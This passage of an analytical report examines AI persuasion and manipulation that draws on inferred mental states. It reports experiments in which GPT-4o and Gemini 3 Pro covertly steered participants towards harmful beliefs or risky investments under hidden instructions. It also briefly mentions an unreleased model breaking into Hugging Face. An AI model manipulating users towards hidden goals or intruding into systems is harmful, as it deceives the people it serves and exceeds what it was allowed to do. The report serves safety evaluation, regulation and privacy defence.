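Shen and colleagues tested hidden steering rather than open debate. They had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as investing, loneliness or privacy. In some conversations, the model had secret instructions to push the person towards a harmful goal, such as depending more on AI or making risky investments. In others, its hidden goal was beneficial, or it had no hidden goal. Some versions of the model also received the person's answers to a long questionnaire about personality, moral values and ambitions. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

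Ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, counting shifts in either direction. People whose adviser had a harmful goal had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief. A conversation can therefore steer people even when they aren't told the model's goal.

The researchers then gave four language models the transcript and the person's initial rating and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for always predicting the average change, so reading the whole conversation made predictions for any one person only slightly more accurate.

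Adding the questionnaire answers mostly made no difference. The correlation for GPT-4o went from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. This suggests that a person's replies already contain most of what these models can use to predict a change. Personalising a message might still make it more effective, because predicting a change is a different task from causing one.

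The models also had an advantage over a live persuader because they read the finished conversation, including any moment when the person agreed or objected. Halfway through, a persuader would have less evidence and would need to know what to say next. But it could make the same kind of prediction after each reply to check whether its approach seemed to be working. Since the predictions used text alone, a company could try this without a camera or a headset.

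### Live signals from the face, eyes, voice and body

No published experiment appears to have compared an AI persuader that receives live readings of a person's gaze, face, voice or body with the same persuader without them. The gaze-timing experiments used live eye movements, but their software made no arguments and could only choose when to interrupt. In the companion experiment, the companion responded to a typed goodbye, and the experiments on personalised conversations used questionnaires and text. Rosenberg's scenario, in which a simulated couple change the subject when a man in augmented reality glasses loses interest, combines abilities that researchers have tested only separately.

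The weak results for personal profiles do not settle whether live signals would help. A profile stays the same throughout a conversation, so it cannot show that the last argument failed, whereas a frown might. But people often say so themselves, and a language model can already use their words.

Accuracy limits the possible gain. Suppose a shop has two sales pitches and each works better on half of its customers. The right pitch sells to 12% of people and the wrong one to 8%, so choosing at random sells to 10%. If a sensor identifies the right pitch with probability q, the gain is

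(2q − 1) × 2 percentage points

A perfect sensor would raise the sales rate from 10% to 12%. One that is right 60% of the time would raise it to 10.4%, which is one extra sale for every 250 customers. If repeated readings raised accuracy to 75%, the sales rate would reach 11%.

Academics would find it hard to detect gains of this size. Detecting an increase from 10% to 10.4% would take about 90,000 people in each group, more than the entire sample in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. A large platform could run such a test routinely and would have no obligation to publish it. The lack of published evidence therefore doesn't show that live signals add nothing. It does count against claims that they would make an AI irresistible, because a very large effect would show up in a much smaller trial.

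Live signals would probably strengthen influence most when people provide no words or clicks, for example when a woman wearing augmented reality glasses walks past a virtual advertisement.

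## Testing AI systems for the ability to infer and exploit mental states

Before releasing a model, some AI developers test whether it can manipulate people. These tests, called capability evaluations, help them decide whether the model needs safeguards. No published evaluation of manipulation appears to give the model live readings of a person's gaze, face or movement.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and trials

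In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to the severe risks in its safety framework, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause extra harm on a severe scale. Google would then have to write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public.

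Google calls this threshold exploratory and gives no figure for how large a change counts as substantial, so an outsider who saw a test result could not tell whether the model had crossed it.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe Google DeepMind's trials on people. They ran nine experiments on the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investing and food supplements. In the investing task, for example, each participant

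1. decided how to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one,
2. either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards that favoured one fund, and
3. split the money again, then chose whether to stake a real-seeming bonus on the result.

The model always had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. For some participants, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. For others, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

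The model influenced people most on investing, where both versions changed more minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake their bonus. It influenced them less on policy and least on supplements, where the version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

Google DeepMind (2026) argues that developers should measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. The trials support this advice. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal, yet the two versions often had about the same effect on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind, but the model may have used them most on people who were already resisting, so this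 doesn't show that they backfire.

The comparison with cards is weakened by the fact that people who chatted with the model could ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this deeper engagement may explain some of the model's success with investors. They also count honest persuasion as success, which is why they call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The trials used only text, and the researchers leave audio, video and highly personalised techniques to future work.

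### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 safety framework included persuasion as one of its main risks, but the company removed persuasion from that group in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Persuasion is also missing from the framework's separate list of risks that OpenAI is still researching.

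To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **New:** the same harm was not possible with older tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

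OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit these criteria. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it chose instead to address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's case on the last criterion is reasonable, because manipulation of voters or customers would usually do its damage gradually, which leaves time to respond. Google largely agrees, and cites the slower pace of harm as a reason not to require very costly security for manipulative models, but it still tests for the capability. Slower harm may make safeguards less urgent, but it is a poor reason to stop testing, particularly if the damage builds up from small effects that nobody notices individually.

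Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping persuasion entirely. He had considered its inclusion a strength of the old framework, because similar frameworks at other companies left it out.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject because of regulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with European and Californian rules and includes harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

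*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face and another model, Astra, came close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks. Neither reason concerns persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the rules.

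### Anthropic, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In April 2024, Anthropic published a study of how persuasive its Claude models were. It measured how much people's agreement with a claim changed after they read an argument, so it did not test whether a model could adapt to a person's reactions during a conversation.

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. Developers who sign the code must assess this risk. They must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless it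 is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluators can be found.

One requirement is that developers test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including the tools it will have. This could mean testing with live signals. On a natural reading, a developer that planned to put its model in glasses with an eye tracker would have to give the model gaze data during the test.

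Methods for testing whether AI systems can infer and exploit mental states are still immature. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the EU's AI Office planned to spend €9.08 million on outside technical help, with one of six contracts devoted to harmful manipulation. The work would include developing evaluation tools.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests advanced models but has no regulation to enforce. Its researchers helped conduct Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion, which likewise used no live signals.

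### A proposed sequence of tests

These evaluations measure whether a model can influence people, but not whether it does so better when it can detect their reactions. Four questions, asked in sequence, would test this, though they are a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Does the signal predict the mental state in new people?
2. Does it add anything to cheap information, such as age or chat text?
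3. Does it still work weeks later and on other devices?
4. Does using it change what people do?

To find out whether a system can infer the mental states of new people, evaluators would test it on people whose data was kept entirely out of training, since accuracy can drop sharply on people it has not seen. They would compare its score with the scores of trivial strategies, such as always answering "yes", and choose the pass mark before seeing the results.

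A signal can predict a mental state well and still be redundant. Suppose gaze alone identifies hesitant shoppers 65% of the time, and the time they spend on a page identifies them 70% of the time. If a model with both is also right 70% of the time, adding gaze has not improved accuracy. Evaluators should therefore train one model on the easily collected data and another on the same data plus the signal, then compare them on the same group of people, none of whom were in the training data.

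Testing over time requires two versions of the model. Evaluators would leave one unchanged after the first day, to measure how well an old recording would work, and update the other with the new data the product would collect. They would also train on data from one headset and test on data from another, since a model may partly be recognising the hardware.

Evaluators should start with the first three questions because they can often answer them with little effort from existing recordings. But a product can do poorly on these questions and still be unsafe, because a system that learns directly from sales doesn't need labels for mental states. If a product adjusts its behaviour to a live signal, evaluators should test its effect on people regardless of the earlier results.

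### Swapping the signals

The experiment on influence needs participants randomly assigned to three groups. The same AI persuader talks to every participant and pursues the same goal. It receives the participant's live signals in the first group, signals recorded from someone else in the second, and no signals in the third.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Live signals against another person's | The value of information about this person |
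| Another person's signals against none | The effect of having a signal to react to, even a wrong one |
| Live signals against none | The total gain from adding the sensor |

The swapped signals are necessary because a sensor may change how a persuader behaves even if the persuader doesn't use it to infer anyone's mental state. For example, the persuader might change the subject whenever the signal moves, and people might prefer a livelier conversation. Suppose 50% of people buy when the persuader has no signals, 53% buy when it has another person's signals, and 53% buy when it has their own. The sensor has raised sales, but not by revealing anything about the customer.

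Wrong signals can also make results worse than having no signals. If the figures were 50% without signals, 48% with swapped signals and 51% with live ones, live signals would beat swapped ones by three percentage points, but a company that installed the sensor would gain only one. An evaluator who left out the group without signals would therefore overstate the commercial benefit.

The choice of whose signals to substitute affects what the experiment measures. If a 70-year-old woman's signals are replaced with a 20-year-old's, the persuader loses clues about her age as well as her mood. Matching people by age and other lasting attributes leaves passing states as the main difference. Alternatively, replaying the woman's own signals from ten minutes earlier would keep nearly everything lasting about her the same and test the value of good timing.

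However, swapped signals can still carry some information about the listener. Most people's attention drifts during a long speech, so a recording from the same point in another conversation may be partly right. The comparison would then understate how much the persuader learns from live signals.

All participants should wear the same sensor and hear the same explanation of it, since people may behave differently when they know they are being monitored. The analysis should also include everyone assigned to a group, even those who left early. In one gaze-timing experiment, dropping the trials that timed out created most of the apparent effect.

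### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose live signals raised a persuader's success rate from 50% to 52.3%, the same shift that Falandays and Spivey found with gaze timing. A trial with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

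where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.523 and 0.5, this gives

n = 7.84 × 0.4995 / 0.000529 ≈ 7,400

Three groups would therefore need about 22,200 decisions in total, enough for one main comparison, which the researchers should choose in advance. Testing all three comparisons with a standard correction for multiple tests would require about 9,900 decisions per group.

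Researchers can reduce the number of people by asking each one to make several decisions, but those decisions are not fully independent. Someone who is easily persuaded about phones may also be easily persuaded about shoes. With m decisions per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person made 40 decisions with a correlation of 0.05, the factor would be 2.95. The trial would need about 550 people per group, compared with 185 if the decisions were independent.

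A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence of safety. With 100 people per group and one decision each, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. The trial would have only a 6% chance of detecting a real gain of 2.3 points, so a developer could run it and truthfully report "no significant effect". A significant result would also be misleading, because the measured difference would have to be at least about 14 points, six times the true size.

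Evaluators should report the largest effect that their data cannot rule out. If a trial with 7,400 people per group found no difference at all, it could rule out gains of more than about 1.6 points. A regulator could then decide whether an effect of that size was acceptable for a product with ten million users. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists large enough samples and statistical power among the ways to show that a test is sound, but it sets no minimum.

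The same arithmetic applies to Google DeepMind's trials. If the three topics had equal numbers of participants, each version of the model talked to about 1,100 people per topic. That is enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points in an outcome near 50%, and some belief measures covered only part of the group. Manipulative instructions often made no significant difference, but the trials could have missed a real difference of several points.

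### Measuring harm and endorsement

A large effect on behaviour is not necessarily harmful. In the investing trials, the model promoted the safe fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and success in promoting either fund counted equally. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of being manipulated from the harm of a bad outcome, but they use changes in belief and behaviour only as a proxy for harmful outcomes.

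A better task would include an option that is worse by the participant's own standards. For example, people could first say how much mobile data they use and how much they want to spend. The persuader would then try to sell them a more expensive plan than they need. The researchers would measure harm as the average overpayment and refund each participant's overpayment afterwards. A persuader that talked people into the cheapest suitable plan would have just as much influence but do no harm.

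Evaluators should also measure whether people endorse the influence once they understand it. After the trial, they could explain what the persuader was trying to do and which signals it used, then offer everyone the chance to reverse their decision. Some people would change their minds after any such explanation, so evaluators should compare reversal rates with and without the signals. If 10% of buyers reversed their decision when the persuader had no signals and 25% did so when it had live signals, access to the signals would seem to have led to sales that buyers don't endorse. Repeating the offer a week later would help to distinguish lasting regret from momentary annoyance.

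These measures can give different results. Access to live signals might raise the sales rate by one percentage point but double the amount customers overpay, because the persuader learns which customers will accept the most expensive plan. A test that counted only sales would miss nearly all of the harm.

### Vulnerable people and the ethics of trials

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose live signals raise the purchase rate from 50% to 70% among lonely people, who make up a tenth of users, and have no effect on anyone else. The average gain is two percentage points, and a trial would need thousands of people per group to detect it. A trial that recruited only lonely people would need about 90 per group.

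Evaluators should name such groups in advance, because anyone who checks 20 groups afterwards can expect one false alarm. They should also test in each country where the product will be sold. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in India and those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The people it is most important to test are also the easiest to harm. Researchers should not, for example, expose people with gambling disorder to a manipulative AI to measure their losses. Akbulut and colleagues limited the risk by inventing the funds, supplements and charities, so that nobody could make a bad investment or take a harmful supplement. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz on it. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

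Invented stakes make a trial safer but less realistic. Someone who gives up part of a $3 bonus may resist manipulation far more strongly when her savings are at risk. Or she may be more suggestible when she is frightened about money, a state that an ethical experiment can't create.

Researchers could get around this by testing helpful influence on vulnerable people. They could give the persuader the goal of getting gamblers to take a break, then compare live, swapped and absent signals as before. If live signals made it more persuasive, that would be evidence that the same sensor could also strengthen a harmful persuader. The evidence would be indirect, because people may be easier to push towards a habit than away from it.

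Deception also complicates consent, because explaining a hidden goal in advance would spoil the experiment. Researchers can instead ask people to agree to learn the full purpose only afterwards, when they should be able to withdraw their data. Being able to withdraw matters more with live signals, because gaze and movement can identify people even after their names are removed. People whose recordings are replayed in other conversations need to consent to that use as well.

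### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Simulated users would avoid most of these ethical problems. A second language model takes the customer's role, so no one is harmed, and a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight.

Simulated users are most useful for finding out what a system does, as in De Freitas and colleagues' test of companion apps. But a model's behaviour can also change when the user is simulated. In Akbulut and colleagues' synthetic conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people, probably because the simulated users behaved differently.

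A simulation is much weaker evidence of how people will respond. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and that tests with simulated users are only as realistic as the simulation. Live signals make this problem worse because a language model has no pupils or heartbeat, so a programmer would have to specify how the simulated user's pupils and heartbeat react. If the programmer assumed that pupils widen when a customer hesitates, a persuader that learned this rule would do very well in the simulation, but its success would only reflect the programmer's assumption.

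Simulation can still narrow down what to test on people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on a simulated player, but only their tests on real people showed that it worked. A simulator could replace some human trials if it had correctly predicted the results of earlier ones, including which groups were most affected. Testers would need to check it again for each new signal and type of product.

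### Testing the model or the product

Developers mostly test models before release, and there are strong reasons to keep doing so. At that stage they can still add safeguards or delay the launch, and one good test can inform decisions about hundreds of products that will use the model.

However, the ability to exploit mental states depends heavily on things outside the model, such as signals from a headset, months of history in the app's memory, and the goal the operator sets. Google DeepMind's trials suggest that the goal alone can change the model's behaviour. The model used manipulative tactics in nearly one in eleven replies when it had a hidden aim and instructions not to deceive, and a business might well give it similar instructions. A developer that tested the model only as a neutral assistant would miss this.

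The EU's code applies to models and not to the products built with them, but developers who follow it should consider the software that a model may foreseeably become part of. The AI Office has begun to discuss how data from real use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such data would help with harms that develop too slowly for a half-hour experiment to detect, such as emotional dependence.

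It makes most sense for the developer to test early with a few plausible signals and goals, and for the company that sells the product to run the three-group experiment with its real sensors and sales target. Results from product tests go out of date because apps change every few weeks, and a company has little reason to publish a result that makes it look bad. But many companies already run randomised experiments on their customers, so adding a group with swapped signals would often be inexpensive.

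Testing only the most advanced models would also miss much of the risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to five to 15 developers. The chapter would not cover a betting site that trained a small model to decide when to offer bonuses, even though such a site has both the behavioural data and a reason to exploit it.

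## Limits on collecting telemetry and inferring mental states

A company can't time an offer to a customer's gaze if it never receives the gaze data. Limits on collection therefore work even against companies that would ignore a rule, but they can also block useful features that need the same data. Limits on inference let a company keep the data but restrict what it may infer. They are more precise but harder to enforce, because outsiders can rarely see what a company's models are doing.

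### Keeping gaze on the headset

Apple designed visionOS, the operating system of its Vision Pro headset, so that apps do not learn where the wearer is looking. The system tracks her eyes and highlights the button she looks at. When she pinches her fingers to select it, the app receives the equivalent of a tap. Meta's Quest Pro headset, released in 2022, processed images of the eyes on the device and deleted them, but it passed gaze data to apps that had the wearer's permission. Google's Android XR, which first appeared on a headset in 2025, also relies on permission. It has one setting for coarse eye data, enough to animate an avatar, and another for precise gaze.

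Apple's rule protects people better, because permission given for one purpose also allows other uses. A player who lets a game track her gaze so she can aim with her eyes also lets it record which advertisements hold her attention. But all three designs require her to trust the headset's maker. Apps may also bypass them, as Maynard and colleagues did by estimating gaze without the eye tracker.

When an app does need gaze, the system can degrade it first. Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, describe earlier work that made people harder to identify by reducing the resolution and frequency of the readings. Other researchers add random noise, but standard methods are vulnerable because successive readings are so similar. Suppose the system adds an independent random error, with a standard deviation of two degrees, to each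 of 72 readings a second. If the wearer stares at one product for a second, an attacker can average the readings and reduce the error to

2 / √72 ≈ 0.24 degrees

Methods that allow for this have to add much more noise. One team found that people still enjoyed a virtual experience with such protection running in real time.

### Why movement is harder to withhold

An immersive game needs the position of the player's head to draw the right picture, and the position of her hands to let her pick anything up. In a multiplayer game, the server must also relay her movements so other players can see her avatar. An operating system can withhold head position from simple windowed apps by drawing them itself, but a game that draws its own world needs that data.

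The alternative is to alter the movement data before sending it. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* that this puts the defender at a disadvantage. Even a slight delay can make the wearer feel sick, so protective software has to change each movement as it happens, without knowing what comes next, while an attacker can record the whole session and analyse it later.

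Earlier defences removed the most obviously identifying information. One sent only rotations, another sent speeds instead of positions, and a system called MetaGuard added noise to body measurements such as height and wingspan. To test this approach, the researchers trained a neural network on more than three hours of *Beat Saber* from each of 500 players. It identified the right player 84.2% of the time from 30 seconds of a single stream of numbers recording how far the left hand was rotated, so hiding someone's height does little to prevent such a model from identifying them.

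### How masking works and what it costs

The researchers' own method, deep motion masking, uses four neural networks to try to change who seems to be moving without changing what they are doing.

1. The first learns to tell whether two recordings show the same game level, whoever is playing.
2. The second learns to tell whether two recordings show the same player, whatever the level.
3. The third alters a player's movements, using 32 random numbers, until the second network sees a different person and the first still sees the same level.
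4. The fourth smooths out the jitter that the third adds.

The random numbers stay the same during a session and change before the next one, so the player would seem to others like the same unfamiliar person throughout a session and a different person in the next.

The researchers tested masking and MetaGuard on 1,000 players, so a random guess would identify a player correctly 0.1% of the time. An unaware attacker trained its model on ordinary recordings. An adapted attacker trained on protected recordings from one session and tried to recognise the same players in another.

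| Attacker's model | No protection | MetaGuard, unaware | MetaGuard, adapted | Masking, unaware | Masking, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.3% | 57.4% | 79.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| LightGBM | 91.0% | 67.0% | 84.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Neural network | 96.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

MetaGuard gave almost no protection against an adapted neural network, because the network learned to ignore the noisy measurements and use the rest. Masking gave far more protection, though the 0.1% in the last cell probably overstates it. The researchers trained their masking program to fool a network of the same design, so a network of a different design might do better against it.

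A stronger attack also remains untested. The researchers published their code, so an attacker who had a player's old, unmasked recordings could mask them hundreds of times with different random numbers. A model trained on the results might learn which habits the masking never hides. Masking has no mathematical guarantee against this. MetaGuard has a guarantee, but only for the measurements to which it adds noise.

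Masking disrupted play only slightly in *Beat Saber*. The program added less than a thousandth of a second of delay. In a survey, 182 people tried to spot the altered recording among four. They flagged masked recordings only slightly more often than untouched ones, which they flagged 18% of the time. In simulated play, masking moved the saber's cut by an average of 6.5 centimetres relative to the centre of the block and changed scores by 0.7%. An error of that size would be unacceptable in remote surgery and could make small buttons in a virtual shop hard to press. The masking program has been trained on only one game.

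Software can distinguish masked from natural movement almost perfectly, so a game company could detect players who use masking and refuse to serve them. Masking also protects only the data that reaches game servers and other players, not the data available to the headset's maker or the app itself.

Masking's main weakness against manipulation is that it hides identity but deliberately preserves actions. Nair and colleagues argue that personal attributes matter less once nobody can link them to a particular person. That is a good argument when the threat is someone compiling a profile over many months, but it does not help a customer who keeps picking up a jacket and putting it down. The shop can respond to her hesitation without knowing who she is, and if she has logged in to pay, it can identify her anyway.

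### The disputes over smart glasses

Smart glasses look like ordinary eyewear but contain cameras and microphones, so they collect data about people who never chose to use them. In a January 2026 survey of 2,128 adults by CNIL, France's data protection regulator, 67% saw the glasses as a risk to privacy, according to its *Smart glasses*. Some schools and courts restrict them in exam rooms and courtrooms. The G7 data protection authorities' *Compendium of approaches on smart glasses* (2026) notes a growing number of reports that workers who review footage may see intimate scenes.

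By the end of the year, the conflict had reached courts and parliaments. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, lists these developments among others:

- In August, the German campaign group HateAid filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers.
- On 2 September, Hamburg's parliament called for a ban on the glasses in swimming pools and on public transport.
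- On 19 November, the Dutch data protection authority, which had examined six models, advised consumers not to buy camera glasses for general use for now.
- On 24 November, Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law.
- On 26 November, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expected a ruling by 24 December.

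Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position on smart glasses. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, has already given its view of how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to them. According to the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), a wearer who shares a video only with a friend is exempt from the GDPR, but one who posts it publicly is not. The maker of the glasses and the provider of their AI have their own duties in either case, and cannot leave it to wearers to warn everybody nearby. Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign* reports that the board also wants clear signals, such as bright lights or sounds.

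Ambrose (2026) makes the best-developed case against new rules, calling them premature in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, published by the US technology think tank ITIF. All 50 US states already have laws about recording conversations, and New York's courts ban filming with phones as well as glasses. Phones can livestream all day with no warning light, and critics once raised similar objections to phone cameras. Most smart glasses do have a light, and Meta's stop recording if someone covers it. Black-market accessories defeat this check, so Ambrose suggests banning them, much as US law bans GPS jammers. Ambrose also points out that blind people use the glasses to identify objects and avoid hazards.

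Ambrose is right that many of the worst abuses need no new offence. But banning the accessories would help only if people understood what the light meant when it was working. In a HateAid study that Soares cites, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise it as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid is campaigning against the glasses, so an independent repeat would be useful. The comparison with phones is also weak because a phone is usually visible when someone films with it, and a law against secret filming does little to help a woman who never finds out she was filmed.

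Ambrose supports a comprehensive federal privacy law, which the United States lacks, while the European regulators and campaigners rely mostly on laws already in force. The two sides are closer than they seem, because both are mainly concerned with recording. A law about recording hardly covers a company that infers a wearer's mood by tracking her eyes with her permission.

### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

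The EU's AI Act directly regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Whether this covers inferences from typing or gaze depends on what counts as biometric data.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (May 2026) interpret the term broadly to include typing rhythm, click patterns, gait, eye tracking and heartbeats, but not the words someone types. The table applies this guidance to seven examples.

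| System | Emotion recognition? | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| An employer infers workers' anger from typing rhythm | Yes | Banned |
| A call centre infers customers' anger from their voices | Yes | High-risk |
| A game infers frustration from gaze and posture | Yes | High-risk |
| A watch infers its wearer's mood from heart rate | Yes | High-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result |
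| A car detects a drowsy driver from gaze and posture | No | Outside these rules |
| A program infers emotion from typed words | No | Outside these rules |
| A shop infers gender from typing rhythm to choose advertisements | No | Must tell customers |

The car and the game may use identical sensors, but the Act treats them differently because it classes fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. Where confusion and mental effort belong is less clear, since they are neither physical states nor typical emotions. Hesitation over a purchase could plausibly count as an intention.

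The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the imbalance of power as the main reason for the ban. A worker can't easily refuse her employer's camera. The ban extends to job interviews and school admissions, but it protects staff, not customers. The Act also cites the technology's limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their review of facial expressions.

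The Commission reads the exceptions for medical and safety reasons narrowly. A therapeutic system has to be a certified medical device, and monitoring staff for stress or burnout does not qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop could not use the exception to catch dishonest cashiers.

The Act leaves unclear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, which are in its definition of emotion recognition but not in the wording of the ban. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* reports that the Commission thinks the ban does cover them, but FPF doubts this. The answer would decide whether an employer may use faces on video calls to predict who is about to resign. FPF also finds it unclear whether the ban applies when emotion recognition is a secondary feature, for example in software that mainly transcribes meetings. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's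 Court of Justice can settle either point.

### Disclosure now, safeguards in December 2027

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk. The company that makes such a system will have to manage its risks, document how it works, allow human oversight and declare its accuracy. Declaring accuracy could be especially useful if regulators ask what it was measured against, because a recogniser can agree with observers and still be wrong about what people feel. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed key deadlines by up to two years. The new deadline for emotion recognition is 2 December 2027.

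Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must tell everyone exposed to it, including children, about it no later than their first exposure. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It would be enough for a game to show a message before it starts, telling players that it records their faces to capture their emotions.

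The AI Act does not require companies to give a reason in that message. A player could learn that the game detects frustration without learning that it offers her a paid shortcut whenever she gets frustrated. The GDPR does require companies to disclose their purposes, but they can do so in a privacy policy that few people read. Until December 2027, the AI Act requires companies to warn players, but not to provide any evidence that the system works.

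### When an inference becomes health data

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it covers gaze and movement data linked to an account even if no one infers an emotion from it. Regulators were using it against emotion recognition before the AI Act existed. FPF describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data. This supports the argument that existing law can address much of the problem, at least in Europe.

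Health data receives stronger protection, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use it. The Court of Justice has interpreted this category broadly in three rulings.

- In 2022, it held that the protection extends to sensitive facts that someone could deduce indirectly from other data.
- In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the deduction is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to make it.
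- In 2024, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

A score for cognitive impairment based on hand movements would almost certainly be health data, even if the model were often wrong. Raw movement data is harder to classify. If every recording that might reveal an illness counted, nearly all headset data would be health data, and ordinary games would need explicit consent to work. But a company could avoid the rule by never writing down a diagnosis if only explicit diagnoses counted. Under the rulings, data can be health data without an explicit diagnosis, but it remains unclear how many of the recordings that might reveal an illness are covered.

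The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. A draft that leaked in November 2025 would have limited the special protection to data that directly reveals facts such as illness, which would have excluded most inferences from telemetry. The Commission left this out of its formal proposal. The dispute is now over AI training, and according to Soares, the position that member states agreed in October 2026 would explicitly let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data. It would also remove the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed, so a company could sometimes continue despite an objection. Together, these two changes could give companies more recordings for building emotion recognisers, though neither would legalise emotion recognition at work.

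### State laws on bodies and brains

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and state laws differ in what they protect. The Illinois biometric privacy law of 2008 is among the strongest, because people can sue companies that collect their biometrics without written consent. But it covers only particular identifiers, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the iris or face. A company would need consent to extract an iris pattern from an eye-tracking camera, but probably not to record only the direction of gaze. Washington's health privacy law of 2023 is broader. It covers health information that a company infers from non-health data, as well as typing and walking patterns that can identify someone.

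Several states have also passed laws on neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. California's 2024 law includes measurements of nerves outside the brain and spinal cord but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Colorado's 2024 law protects neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. Connecticut's law covers only measurements of the brain and spinal cord.

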